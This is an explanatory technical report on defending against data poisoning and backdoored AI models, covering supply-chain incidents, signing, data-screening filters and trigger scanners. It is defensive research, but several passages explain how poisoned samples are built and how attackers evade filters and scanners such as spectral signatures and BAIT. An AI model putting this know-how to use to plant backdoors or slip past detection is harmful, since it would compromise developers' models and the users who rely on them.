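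Checking each downloaded picture against a hash supplied by the dataset's publisher stops the buyer of an expired domain from swapping the picture, but only if the publisher hashed the original. If the domain changed hands earlier, the publisher may have hashed the poisoned picture, which will pass every check. Strict checking also throws away harmless data, because a picture that a website has resized no longer matches its hash.

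For a site like Wikipedia, the developer has to freeze a snapshot, and should vary its timing so that an attacker cannot plan an edit around it. Suppose editors remove malicious edits after 30 minutes. If the snapshot captures each article at a random moment in a two-week period, the chance that it includes a particular malicious edit is:

30 minutes ÷ 20,160 minutes ≈ 0.15%

The attacker can keep trying, but every attempt gives the editors another chance to ban the account. The developer can also wait a few days after taking the snapshot, then drop any edits that editors have since reversed.

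Waiting also helps with software. Truesec's *Compromised @redhat-Cloud-Services Npm Packages Distribute Credential-Stealing Worm* recommends automatically rejecting any JavaScript package version that is less than 48 hours old. The same rule for Python would have blocked the poisoned versions of LiteLLM, which were available for much less than 48 hours. But a delay works only if somebody notices the problem before it ends, and people are unlikely to report an odd comment on an abandoned blog. Delays also hold up urgent security fixes.

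A frozen copy of the training data is also useful after training. Banerjee suggests that a developer who could guarantee that nobody had tampered with the copy could run all of it through the finished model and watch for misbehaviour, which might reveal both the backdoor and its trigger. For the example corpus, this would take about a third as much computing as the training run. Banerjee warns that such a guarantee is hard to achieve for a dataset.

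### Limiting who can change data and code

Someone with enough access can change a file and its stored hash together. The developer should therefore keep the hashes under separate control, give people only the access they need, and require a second person to approve every change to the data or training code. A reviewer can still approve a poisoned sample that looks normal.

Automated jobs need limits too. In May 2026, an attacker proposed a code change to TanStack, a family of web-development packages. An automated job ran the attacker's code with TanStack's permissions before anyone had accepted the change, according to SLSA (2026), a project that sets security standards for building software. The code planted files that a later job used when it published new versions of the packages.

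### Signing models and datasets

A hash from an untrustworthy website proves very little, because whoever replaced the file could have replaced the hash too. A digital signature links the hash to a publisher. The main scheme for AI is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), which Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe. It works like this:

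1. The publisher hashes every file in a release, which can include the weights, settings and datasets.
2. The publisher puts the hashes in one list and signs it with a secret key.
3. The user hashes the downloaded files, compares them with the list, and checks the signature with the publisher's public key.

Publishers can sign models with Sigstore, a free signing service, instead of guarding a secret key for years. It checks the publisher's login and issues a certificate valid for about ten minutes, long enough to sign one model. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that a public log records each signing, so a company can notice if a rogue employee releases a model in its name.

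In December 2026, Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* disclosed a bug in Sigstore that let an attacker with one stolen login token forge valid signatures indefinitely. Sigstore's maintainers had released fixes on 22 November, the day Chainguard reported the bug.

NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype on Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets, that signs models automatically on upload. Users have been slower to check signatures. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) notes that enforcing signatures at download is still manual.

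Publishers also often sign only some of the files in a model release. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that changes the unsigned templates and settings but leaves the signed weights unchanged. Signing and checking the whole release would prevent this attack, but few publishers of open models do so.

Many people also run a different file from the one the developer signed. Someone, often a third party, quantizes the model, storing each weight with fewer bits so that it fits on an ordinary computer. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 of the 200 most-downloaded model repositories in GGUF, a popular format for quantized models. None recorded enough information for an outsider to repeat the quantization and confirm that it produced exactly the same file.

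Better records could solve much of this. For four of the repositories, Liu and Tsai worked out the missing compiler setting and, where necessary, the exact quantization recipe, and then recreated seven of eight files exactly. A match shows that whoever quantized the model did it honestly, but the files will also match if the original weights contain a backdoor.

### Build attestations and the Miasma worm

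A build attestation is a signed record of how a build system produced a file, including the source code it used. At SLSA Build Level 2, a hosted service runs the build and signs the record. Level 3 also requires the service to isolate builds, so that one cannot affect another or reach the signing key. npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, provides Level 2. *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (Nesbitt, 2026) found that the usual attestation on PyPI, the main registry for Python packages, records who published a file, not how it was built.

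In the TanStack attack, the planted code stole a login token from the publishing job's memory, and the attacker used it to publish 84 malicious files. The files' attestations were valid and named the correct project and build process. According to the SLSA project, a Level 3 system would have prevented this attack.

Three weeks later, Miasma, a variant of the same worm, hit Red Hat, a large software company. *Attackers Hijack Red Hat npm Scope to Steal Cloud Secrets* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that an attacker published malicious versions of 32 official Red Hat packages within 72 seconds on 1 June 2026. Installing any of them ran the worm, which stole passwords and keys and used them to try to infect more packages. Microsoft (2026) confirmed that the packages carried "authentic provenance signatures", because the attacker had published them through Red Hat's real build process.

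Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026) reports a preliminary finding that someone used a compromised GitHub account to change the source code. If so, Level 3 alone would not have stopped the attack, because an isolated system would still have built the malicious code. Requiring a second person to approve source changes might have stopped it.

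Miasma then spread through code repositories instead of packages. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* reports that on 5 June GitHub disabled 73 Microsoft code repositories, including one for fine-tuning language models. The attackers had added files that could run the worm as soon as a developer opened a project in certain coding tools. They used an account they had exploited 17 days earlier, which suggests that nobody had replaced its credentials or that the attackers had stolen them again. NSFOCUS attributes the worm to TeamPCP, the group behind the LiteLLM attack.

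None of these accounts mentions a poisoned model or dataset. But the worm stole credentials for GitHub and the major cloud services, where many companies keep their training code and data.

Attestations can still help after an attack. In December 2024, attackers compromised Ultralytics, which makes image-recognition software. The first malicious versions had valid attestations, but a later batch, uploaded with a stolen token, had none, so investigators could tell the two apart. SLSA also notes that the TanStack jobs that published malicious packages had ended in failure. An alert for packages published by failed jobs could have revealed the attack within minutes.

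### File formats and malware scanning

Many older models come as pickle files, which use Python's general format for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the object, and an attacker can add an instruction that runs any program on the user's computer. Safetensors, a newer format, stores only the weights and their names, types and sizes, so it contains no instructions to run.

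A safe weights file can still come with unsafe software. Some models need their own Python code, and the programs that load a model can have flaws like those Unit 42 found. The safest place to first open an unfamiliar model is therefore an isolated machine with no network connection and no stored passwords.

Malware scanners search model files for known malicious code and suspicious instructions, but they may miss code that is new or well disguised. Converting a backdoored model from pickle to Safetensors removes any malicious code from the file but leaves the backdoor in the weights unchanged.

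### Proof of training

A developer can sign a dataset and a model without having trained the model on that dataset. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that no efficient way existed to cryptographically link a model to its dataset.

In one approach, proof of learning, the developer saves checkpoints throughout training and records which examples were used between them. A verifier then repeats some of the segments between checkpoints and checks that the resulting weights are close to the saved ones. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) points out that checking every segment means repeating the entire training run, and that the developer may have secretly trained the starting weights on other data.

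Suppose a dishonest developer trains on the example corpus but leaves the 250 poisoned documents out of the records. The run has 1,000 segments, and the verifier repeats 10 at random, which takes about 1 percent of the original training compute. If the documents are scattered at random, the verifier has a 92 percent chance of repeating at least one segment that contained poison. If they are all in one segment, the chance is 1 percent. Even after repeating a poisoned segment, the verifier could miss the poison, because calculations on AI chips vary slightly between runs. One extra document among 260,000 might change the weights so little that the difference looks like normal variation.

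Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, added two checks. The developer commits in advance to a random seed, which determines random choices such as the order of the data, and so cannot pick a convenient one afterwards. The verifier also tests whether each checkpoint does unusually well on the examples it is supposed to have just seen, because models temporarily overfit to recent data. This is similar to membership inference, except that the verifier has the list of examples to test. In experiments, these methods caught all the known attacks on proof of learning.

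*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) notes that these methods require the verifier to see the developer's confidential data, weights and code. The methods also do not work if the developer cannot know all of the data before training, as in reinforcement learning, where the model produces new data as it learns.

Zero-knowledge proofs could keep the data secret. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, in which the developer commits to a dataset and weights, then proves that training on the dataset produced the weights. Such systems are still prototypes. *Training Witnesses* (2026) describes cryptographic proofs of training as needing a lot of computation, and some of them work only for tiny models. It proposes a faster method that could also prove that a developer did not use particular data.

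Even a perfect proof that the model came from the declared data would not protect an honest developer from the attacker in the example corpus, because the 250 poisoned documents are part of that data.

### A worked example

Suppose the software company that wants a bug-fixing agent downloads a quantized open model and a public fine-tuning dataset. It checks both, along with its training software:

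| Check | Tampering it would reveal | Tampering it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the dataset with the publisher's hashes | Someone replaced a file after the publisher hashed it | The file was already poisoned |
| Wait before using a new dataset version | Someone added poison that other users quickly noticed | Nobody noticed the poison |
| Check the developer's signature on the original weights | Someone re-uploaded an altered copy | The developer planted a backdoor, or an attacker signed with stolen credentials |
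| Recreate the quantized file from those weights | Whoever quantized the model altered it | The original weights contained a backdoor |
| Check the training software's build attestations | Someone uploaded a package without using the real build process | An attacker took over the real process, as with Miasma |
| Scan the model files for malware | A file contains known malicious code | The malicious code is new, or the backdoor is in the weights |
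| Compare the model's hash again before each deployment | Someone swapped the model after approval | The approved model was already backdoored |

The last check is for an attack Banerjee describes, in which someone with access to the company's servers replaces the finished model with a poisoned one.

Suppose the dataset has 100,000 examples, and a contributor added 34 poisoned samples before the publisher computed the hashes. Every check in the table would pass. In the fine-tuning tests by Souly and colleagues, about that many poisoned samples were enough for an 80 percent attack success rate. The company would have to examine the data itself to find the poisoned samples.

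## Screening the training data for poisoned samples

The oldest methods for finding poisoned samples in a dataset train a trial model on the data and look for examples that the model processes unusually.

### Spectral signatures

A backdoored image classifier has to react strongly to the trigger, because the trigger overrides everything else in the picture. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, used this reaction to find the poison. Suppose an attacker adds marked pictures of planes to a dataset and labels them "bird". The defender then does the following:

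1. Train a network on all the data, including any poison.
2. For every picture labelled "bird", record its features, the list of numbers that one of the network's last layers produces.
3. Find the direction in which these lists vary most.
4. Score each picture by its distance from the average along that direction.
5. Drop the pictures with the highest scores and train a new network on the rest.

If R(x) is the list for picture x, R̄ is the average for the class, and v is the direction of greatest variance, then:

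score(x) = ((R(x) − R̄) · v)²

The defender has to guess the largest number of poisoned samples the class could contain, and drops one and a half times that many.

The tests used CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training pictures per class, with 250 or 500 poisoned pictures added to one class. The method usually removed all but a few of the poisoned pictures. In the hardest case it missed 57 of 250, but the attack success rate still fell from 74.2 to 2.0 percent, close to the 1.2 percent for a clean network. The same calculation did not work on raw pixels, because only the trained features amplify the trigger.

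Tran and colleagues proved that the method separates the two groups if their averages are far enough apart:

(distance between the averages)² ≥ 6σ² ÷ ε

Here σ² is the largest variance of either group in any direction, and ε is the poisoned share of the class. If 5 percent of the class is poisoned, the two groups' averages must be about 11 standard deviations apart. If one example in a million is poisoned, they must be about 2,500 apart. The method can work at smaller distances, but the formula shows why rare poison is harder to find.

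### Activation clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, also examine the internal activity of a trial network. The network labels a marked 3 and a real 4 as "4" for different reasons, so the activity in its last hidden layer should differ too. The defender records this activity for every example in a class, compresses each record to about ten numbers, and divides the records into two groups with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm.

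K-means always produces two groups, even from clean data, so the defender still has to decide whether one of them is poison. The groups' relative size is a clue, since clean classes often split fairly evenly, and 70:30 at worst, while a class with 15 percent poison split 85:15. A more reliable test is to train a new model without the suspicious group and let it classify that group. The new model will label real 4s as 4s, but most of the poisoned 3s as 3s.

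With 10 percent poison, the method sorted 99.97 percent of handwritten digits correctly, compared with 58.6 percent for clustering the raw pixels. It also worked on film reviews, where the poisoned samples were positive reviews with a made-up signature added and the label changed to negative. The most typical words in the smaller group included "good" and "fun", which are unusual in negative reviews, as well as the signature.

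### How attackers hid from both methods

Spectral signatures and activation clustering both assume that the network represents poisoned samples differently from clean samples with the same label. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, designed poisoned samples that break this assumption. They added the trigger to some extra images but kept their correct labels, so the network could no longer rely on the trigger alone. They also used faint or partial triggers in the training data and the full trigger only in the attack.

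The table shows the results on CIFAR-10 with 150 mislabelled pictures. The Blend attack overlays a faint image on the whole picture, and the adaptive attack uses small patches with the new disguise.

| Attack | Success without screening | Poison found by spectral signatures | Success afterwards | Poison found by clustering | Success afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.9% | 98.0% | 1.3% | 100% | 1.1% |
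| Blend | 89.0% | 53.8% | 58.6% | 0% | 87.8% |
| Adaptive patches | 97.5% | 10.0% | 93.1% | 0% | 97.5% |

A stronger method from 2021, SPECTRE, found 96.4 percent of the Blend poison but none of the adaptive patches. The disguise worked much less well with 1,000 poisoned pictures. Spectral signatures also threw away 15 percent of the data even though none of it was poisoned.

Clean-label poison is also hard to separate from clean data. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes poisoned pictures with correct-looking labels and no visible trigger. The researchers told the defender which class contained the poison, and the defender used spectral signatures to flag 135 of the 800 pictures in that class. In most tests, none of the 100 poisoned pictures was flagged.

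The trial network has to come from someone the defender trusts. *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning* (2019) describes how an attacker who controls training can make a network represent clean and poisoned inputs almost identically.

### Filters for text

Both methods divide the data by label, and pretraining text has no labels. Text filters look at the wording instead.

A filter for improbable wording can catch triggers that do not fit the sentence. ONION, a defence from 2021, removes one word at a time and uses a small language model to measure how much the perplexity falls:

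suspicion of a word = perplexity with the word − perplexity without it

If the nonsense word "cf" in the middle of a question raises its perplexity from 40 to 120, its score is 80. ONION normally cleans the prompts a finished model receives, but a developer can apply the same score to training data. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, tested it on prompts to a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, which they had backdoored to give abusive answers:

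| Trigger | Attack success without ONION | With ONION |
|---|---|---|
| The rare token "cf" | 83.5% | 29.4% |
| A fixed, ordinary sentence | 96.3% | 80.6% |
| A particular sentence structure | 96.3% | 86.6% |
| The writing style of another language model | 83.5% | 53.7% |

Another kind of filter looks for words that predict a label too well. Hasan and Hossain (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, describe DeBITE, which gives each word a z-score for how unevenly it is spread across the labels and removes the words with the highest scores. Suppose half of all reviews are negative, and a word appears in 50 reviews, all of them negative. Its z-score is:

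(1 − 0.5) ÷ √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 50) ≈ 7.1

A word can appear with one label far too often for chance and still be legitimate, as "dreadful" might with a negative label, so the filter also removes useful words. If the text has no labels, the developer needs a substitute for them, such as a mark on every answer that contains a computer command. The developer can then look for phrases that appear unusually often in the prompts for those answers.

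Near-duplicate removal compares short runs of words and deletes documents that share most of them. If an attacker posts the same page hundreds of times, it removes the extra copies. It would not catch the same 50-token comment on different 1,000-token pages, because two such pages share only about 2 percent of their five-token runs. It would also miss the poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues used, since each combined different ordinary text with different random tokens.

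A language model can check the data for meaning as well as wording, and might flag an answer that sends a file to an unknown address for no reason. Running a large model over the whole example corpus would be expensive, so it makes sense to run cheaper filters first. The model's input also includes whatever the attacker wrote, which could contain instructions to approve the document.

### What a flag is worth

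Suppose a filter catches every poisoned document and wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of the rest. On the example corpus, it would flag about 260,000 documents, of which 250 are poisoned. The table compares this with a fine-tuning set of 10,000 examples. By the formula from Souly and colleagues, about 32 poisoned samples in that set would give an 80 percent attack success rate.

| | Example corpus | Fine-tuning set |
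|---|---|---|
| Harmless items flagged | 260,000 | 10 |
| Poisoned items flagged | 250 | 32 |
| Share of flagged items that are poisoned | 0.1% | 76% |
| Time to read them all at a minute each | 180 days without breaks | 42 minutes |

The filter is equally accurate in both cases, but about one document in a million is poisoned in the corpus, compared with about one example in 300 in the fine-tuning set.

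If a second filter had the same accuracy and its mistakes were unrelated to the first filter's, it would reduce the 260,000 harmless documents to 260, and about half of the remaining documents would be poisoned. But two filters that both look for strange wording will tend to flag the same harmless documents, such as tables, computer logs and bad translations.

But the developer can delete all 260,000 flagged documents without reading them. This would remove only 0.1 percent of the corpus, which is unlikely to hurt the model unless the filter disproportionately flags one language or subject. In a small fine-tuning set, each example matters more, but the developer can easily read the flagged ones.

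### Tracing a bad output back to its source

If someone has already seen the model misbehave, the developer can search for the training examples responsible. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) explains influence functions, which estimate, without retraining the model, how adding or removing one training example would change its output. Developers can apply the method to language models with billions of parameters.

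A simpler version compares the gradient of each training example, which describes how training on that example would change the weights, with the gradient of the bad output. If the two point in nearly the same direction, training on the example makes that output more likely. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) made this fast enough to process 939,343 fine-tuning examples in about an hour on eight high-end chips, mainly by calculating gradients for only the last four blocks of the network.

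One test of the method used models that had become broadly harmful after fine-tuning on insecure code. The method had to distinguish 6,000 examples of insecure code from 6,000 similar examples of secure code, using only the models' harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. The AUC was 0.865 for a Mistral model but 0.604 for a Qwen model, which is not much better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

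The researchers then removed the 20 percent of a public fine-tuning set whose gradients were most similar to those of unsafe answers. Models trained on the rest were up to 22 percent less vulnerable to an automated jailbreak, and the method did better than a language model reviewer. Nobody had deliberately poisoned that dataset, so the result shows that comparing gradients can identify harmful examples that look innocent, but it doesn't establish whether the method can detect a backdoor.

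Tracing has to start from a bad output, so it is most useful after an incident or after a scan of the finished model has found a suspected trigger.

### Triggers that are topics or tasks

*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) notes that an attacker can use a concept as the trigger, in which case there may be no odd word for a filter to find.

In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) used a whole task as the trigger. They added ten poisoned examples to 1,000 harmless ones. In one version, each poisoned example paired a request for a poem with an answer that included a word the attacker wanted to promote, such as a country's name. With the most effective settings, 11 of 12 models included the attacker's content in more than 70 percent of their poems. The average across all settings was 38.8 percent. The content appeared in only about 0.5 percent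 of answers to other tasks, and scores on standard benchmarks changed by about one percentage point.

Sun and colleagues did not test any defences, and their poison might be easier to find than it sounds. The ten poisoned examples were the only ones of their kind in the training set, and the most effective ones repeated the attacker's content five times each. A developer could notice this by checking which names and numbers were most common for each task. The attack also depended on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. When the researchers trained all the weights, the average success rate dropped to 4.7 percent.

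### Subliminal learning

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that a model can pick up a trait from seemingly unrelated data, an effect they called subliminal learning. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) summarises the experiment. A "teacher" model, told to love owls, wrote sequences of numbers, and a filter removed any output that mentioned the trait. A "student" copy of the same original model, fine-tuned on the numbers, then chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Harmful tendencies spread in the same way.

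The student has to start from the same weights as the teacher, at least in this version. Cloud and colleagues proved that a small enough training step on any of the teacher's output will move such a student's weights towards the teacher's. A reviewer can't find the signal by reading the numbers, because it lies in exactly which ones the teacher chose, not in what they mean.

Gisler and colleagues showed that ordinary sentences can also pass a trait from one model to another. A teacher model with a preference for dolphins paraphrased 1,000 sentences about other subjects, and a language model removed every paraphrase that was not almost perfectly faithful. Training on the remaining paraphrases still raised the student model's preference for dolphins by 19 points, and by 18 points when the sentences insulted dolphins. The effect was strong for only two of the five animals they tried.

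Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. One student model mentioned wolves in 50.4 percent of its answers with the system prompt from training, but in only 12.9 percent without it. Nief and colleagues studied open models, and could not check how OpenAI fine-tunes the models in which Cloud and colleagues found the effect most reliably. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) found that traits usually weaken or hold steady along a chain of models in which each trains the next.

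*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes a less fragile attack. The researchers told a teacher model to admire a person, country or religion and to answer ordinary questions briefly, then removed every answer that hinted at the target. One answer that remained, to a question about APIs, was "A software intermediary". Models from other companies still picked up the admiration when trained on the remaining answers. With data from a teacher that admired Ronald Reagan, the attack success rate was 96 percent for one Qwen model and 74 percent for a Llama model, but only 6 percent for a newer Gemma model. The attack can also make the admiration appear only when a password is given, which makes it a backdoor.

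Draganov and colleagues tried 11 defences on the data, and none stopped the attack consistently. The defences included spectral signatures, activation clustering, and a language model given the target and an exact description of the attack. Rewriting every answer with another model did not work reliably either. A classifier trained on labelled examples of the poison picked the right one of five categories only about 30 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing.

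The attacker needs to poison a large share of the dataset. Most of the poisoned datasets contained only poisoned samples, and success depended on the percentage of poisoned samples rather than their number. Poisoning 2,000 samples out of 5,000 worked as well as poisoning 4,000 out of 10,000. A data vendor could realistically control that much of a dataset, as could a teacher model that generates an entire fine-tuning set.

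Checking the teacher model therefore makes more sense than checking its answers. Gisler and colleagues suggest recording which model generated each dataset and testing that model for unwanted traits. A tester might not need to guess the exact trait, since *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that related traits tend to spread together.

Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, found a way to look for a trait without knowing what it is. The teacher writes several datasets for different tasks, and the developer fine-tunes a fresh copy of the same model on each. A trait should change the weights in much the same way every time, while the skills needed for each task vary. The method therefore favours directions with a high average change and a low variance:

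trait direction ∝ S⁻¹ × (average change in the weights)

S measures how much the changes vary between datasets. In a simple case, S⁻¹ divides each average by its variance. A skill with an average change of 10 and a variance of 25 scores 0.4, while a trait with an average change of only 1 but a variance of 0.01 scores 100. The developer then exaggerates the change in that direction and checks which topics start to appear in the model's output. In tests with a 7-billion-parameter model, this revealed its favourite animal, and removing the direction suppressed the preference with almost no loss of skill. The method always returns some direction, so a person has to judge whether it is a trait.

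### When to screen and what to do with flagged items

Developers should screen the data after all other processing, just before training, because a script run after screening could add or change examples. They should then hash the screened files and train only on files that still match their hashes. Contractors' answers, user ratings and agent records arrive in batches, and each batch needs its own screening. Methods that require a trial model are practical for fine-tuning sets but take a lot of compute on pretraining data.

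For a pretraining corpus, the developer can drop every document the filter flags, keep a copy of the dropped documents, and read a few hundred of them. For a fine-tuning set, someone should read every flagged example and group the flags by source, since ten flags from one contractor are more worrying than one flag from each of ten contractors. Flagged items should stay out of training until someone has cleared them.

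If a reviewer confirms one poisoned sample, the developer should search the whole dataset for whatever makes it unusual, such as a phrase, a web address or an author. An exact search has almost no false positives and can find poison that the filter missed. The developer should also set aside everything else from the same source, and keep the suspected trigger to test the finished model.

### Testing the screen with known poison

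A developer can measure how well a screen works by planting poisoned samples in a copy of the data and not telling the reviewers where they are. The samples should include triggers based on rare tokens, ordinary phrases, topics and writing styles, as well as poisoned examples with correct labels, because success at catching one type is weak evidence of success at catching the others. For example, the language model reviewer that failed against Phantom Transfer had stopped older attacks.

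If the screen catches all 30 planted samples of one type, the developer can be 95 percent confident that it catches at least 90 percent of that type. If it catches 100 out of 100, the developer can be equally confident that it catches at least 97 percent. The developer needs to measure the false positive rate separately, on data it has good reason to trust, and measuring a rate as low as 0.1 percent takes at least 10,000 harmless examples.

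Besides counting the poisoned samples caught, the developer should train a small model on the screened copy and try the planted triggers, because an attack can succeed with the samples that remain. For comparison, Draganov and colleagues removed 10 percent of the data at random. A screen that weakens the attack no more than random deletion is not detecting the poison.

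## Scanning a trained model for hidden triggers

A company that downloads a model usually gets the weights but not the training data, so it can't screen the data for poisoned examples. It can still search the model for an input that acts as a trigger, a method called trigger inversion. A working trigger is strong evidence of a backdoor, because anyone can try it and watch the model's behaviour change. A search that finds nothing is much harder to interpret.

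### Neural Cleanse

The best-known early method, *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019), is for image classifiers. It is based on the idea that a backdoor gives a model a shortcut. Making a clean model classify a stop sign as a speed-limit sign requires changing much of the image. If the model has a backdoor triggered by a sticker, changing a few pixels is enough to make it classify any sign as a speed-limit sign.

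The defender needs the weights and some clean pictures, and treats each class in turn as the attacker's possible target:

1. Create a pattern and a mask. The mask is a grid of numbers from 0 to 1 that sets how strongly the pattern covers each pixel.
2. Apply the same pattern and mask to clean pictures from all the classes.
3. Adjust both in small steps, so that the model puts more of the pictures in the target class and the mask shrinks.
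4. When nearly all the pictures end up in the target class and the mask has stopped shrinking, record the size of the mask.

If x is a picture, m the mask and d the pattern, then:

altered picture = (1 − m) × x + m × d
quantity to minimise = loss for the target class + λ × (sum of the numbers in m)

The constant λ sets how much a small mask matters compared with a successful attack.

The defender then looks for a class with an abnormally small mask:

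anomaly score = (median size − size for this class) ÷ (1.4826 × median distance from the median)

The factor 1.4826 makes the score comparable to a number of standard deviations. A score above 2 counts as a sign of a backdoor. Suppose nine classes need masks of between 60 and 90 pixels, and the tenth needs only 8. If the median size is 73.5 and the median distance from it is 7.5, the tenth class scores 65.5 ÷ (1.4826 × 7.5) ≈ 5.9. In tests by Wang and colleagues, every backdoored model scored above 3 and every clean model scored below 2.

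The method assumes a small trigger that works on every picture. A trigger would not stand out if it covered most of the picture, or if the model had many triggers that each led to a different class. The method also needs enough classes for a meaningful comparison.

### Why text is harder

The same kind of search can work on a language model that chooses from a few fixed answers. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, tested it on ten small models that labelled film reviews as positive or negative. Five had a backdoor triggered by the phrase "Tell me seriously". The researchers built up possible triggers one token at a time, keeping the best 20 at each length, and recovered the whole phrase from two models. Their measurements also separated all five backdoored models from the clean ones. They had to rule out words like "magnificent", which legitimately make a review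 more positive.

A chatbot has no list of classes to go through. Shen, Cheng and colleagues point out in *BAIT* (2025) that with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, an attacker's seven-token output could be any of 32,000⁷ sequences, or about 3 × 10³¹. The defender would have to search for a trigger for each one. Each search is also harder than with pictures, because pixels can change gradually but there is no token halfway between "cat" and "dog".

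Shen and colleagues adapted five existing methods to search for the trigger and the output together. In one test, four of them settled at a loss of around 4.5, while the real trigger and output had a loss of 0.1. Across all the open models they scanned, the five methods averaged an AUC of 0.61, not much better than guessing.

### Searching for the attacker's output

BAIT, the method that Shen and colleagues developed, ignores the trigger and looks for the attacker's output. Training on a fixed sentence teaches a model that the trigger leads to the sentence, but also that each word of the sentence leads to the next. A defender can test for the second effect without the trigger:

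1. Take about 20 ordinary prompts.
2. Pick a token from the vocabulary and add it after each prompt, as if the model had started its answer with it.
3. Average the model's next-token probabilities over the 20 prompts, and add the most likely token to all of them.
4. Repeat until the sequence is up to 20 tokens long, but give up early if the probability is spread over many tokens.
5. Average the probabilities of the chosen tokens to get a score for the sequence.
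6. Do this for every token in the vocabulary, and flag the model if any sequence scores above 0.9.

A model normally continues a sentence that starts with "We" differently after a question about cooking than after one about national parks, so no continuation has a high average probability across questions. A backdoored model continues with the attacker's sentence after both questions, so that continuation has a high average.

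With only 20 prompts, the averages can be misleading. In one model, the attacker's output began "We have kidnapped you", but after "We", the token "are" had an average probability of 0.26 and "have" only 0.17. When several tokens are this close, BAIT also checks what would follow each one. The most likely token after "We are" had a probability of 0.17, while "kidnapped" had a probability of 0.99 after "We have", so BAIT chose "have".

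Shen and colleagues derived an approximate lower limit on the probability of each correct token, given the ones before it:

Q(t) ≥ r × α^(2t/m) ÷ [r × α^((t−1)/m) + (1 − r) × (1 − β^(1/m)) ÷ (V − 1)]

Here t is the token's position in the output, m is the output's length, V is the vocabulary size, and r is the poisoned share of the training data. α is the average probability of the attacker's whole output when the trigger is present, and β is the average probability of the right answer on clean examples. If 1 percent of the training data is poisoned, with α = 0.8, β = 0.15, m = 10 and V of about 128,000, the lower limit is about 0.78. If only one example in a million is poisoned, as in the example corpus, the lower limit for the last token falls to about 0.3. The real probability could still be high, but the formula no longer guarantees it.

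BAIT had an average AUC of 0.98 on 122 open models and took about 13 minutes per model. It needs only next-token probabilities, not the weights, so it can scan some models through a company's public service. The researchers also poisoned three models through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and BAIT recovered the attacker's output exactly from two of them and most of it from the third.

An attacker can try to evade BAIT by scattering pieces of the attacker's output through clean answers. This worked when 20 percent of the training examples were poisoned and another 20 percent were decoys, but the model's answers got about a third worse, and the model gave the attacker's output on about 9 percent of prompts without the trigger. Choosing a behaviour with no fixed wording would be simpler, since BAIT was mainly designed for backdoors that always produce the same text.

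### Microsoft's scanner

The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues described in February 2026 looks for the trigger by getting the model to output likely candidates, which avoids searching all possible text. It needs the model's weights, but takes fairly little compute because it does not train anything or compute gradients.

First, the scanner gives the model only the special tokens that normally come just before a user's message. With no message to answer, the model tends to make one up, often by repeating something from its fine-tuning data. The scanner repeats this under 510 decoding settings, which control how each token is chosen from the model's probabilities. One setting always takes the most likely token, nine compare several continuations at once, and 500 add different kinds and amounts of randomness. Depending on the group of backdoored models, 42 to 95 percent of the outputs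 contained the trigger.

Privacy auditors use the same kind of extraction, but the scanner then tests whether any of the extracted text changes what the model does.

The second step looks for recurring strings. The scanner removes duplicate outputs, groups the rest by the short runs of characters they share, and takes the largest group. It keeps the runs that appear in at least a third of that group's outputs and joins the overlapping ones into longer strings.

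Third, the scanner cuts these strings into sequences of two, five and ten tokens, places each one before a few ordinary prompts, and measures three things:

- *Attention pattern.* Attention is the mechanism that determines how much each token affects the processing of later ones. In backdoored models, the tokens of a trigger strongly affected each other but had little effect on how the model processed the rest of the prompt.
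- *Entropy of the output.* Entropy measures how unpredictable the next token is. It is about 6.9 if 1,000 tokens are equally likely, and 0 if one token is certain. A trigger that leads to a fixed sentence makes entropy collapse.
- *Change in output.* The scanner measures how likely the model's normal answer still is after the candidate is added. A real trigger makes it much less likely.

It combines them into one score:

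score = a × attention to the candidate + b × entropy + c × log probability of the normal answer

The last term is scaled for vocabulary size, and small penalties apply to candidates that make the model stop immediately or repeat one token. A lower score is more suspicious. The researchers used weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 for backdoors with a fixed output, and 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 for backdoors that produce insecure code.

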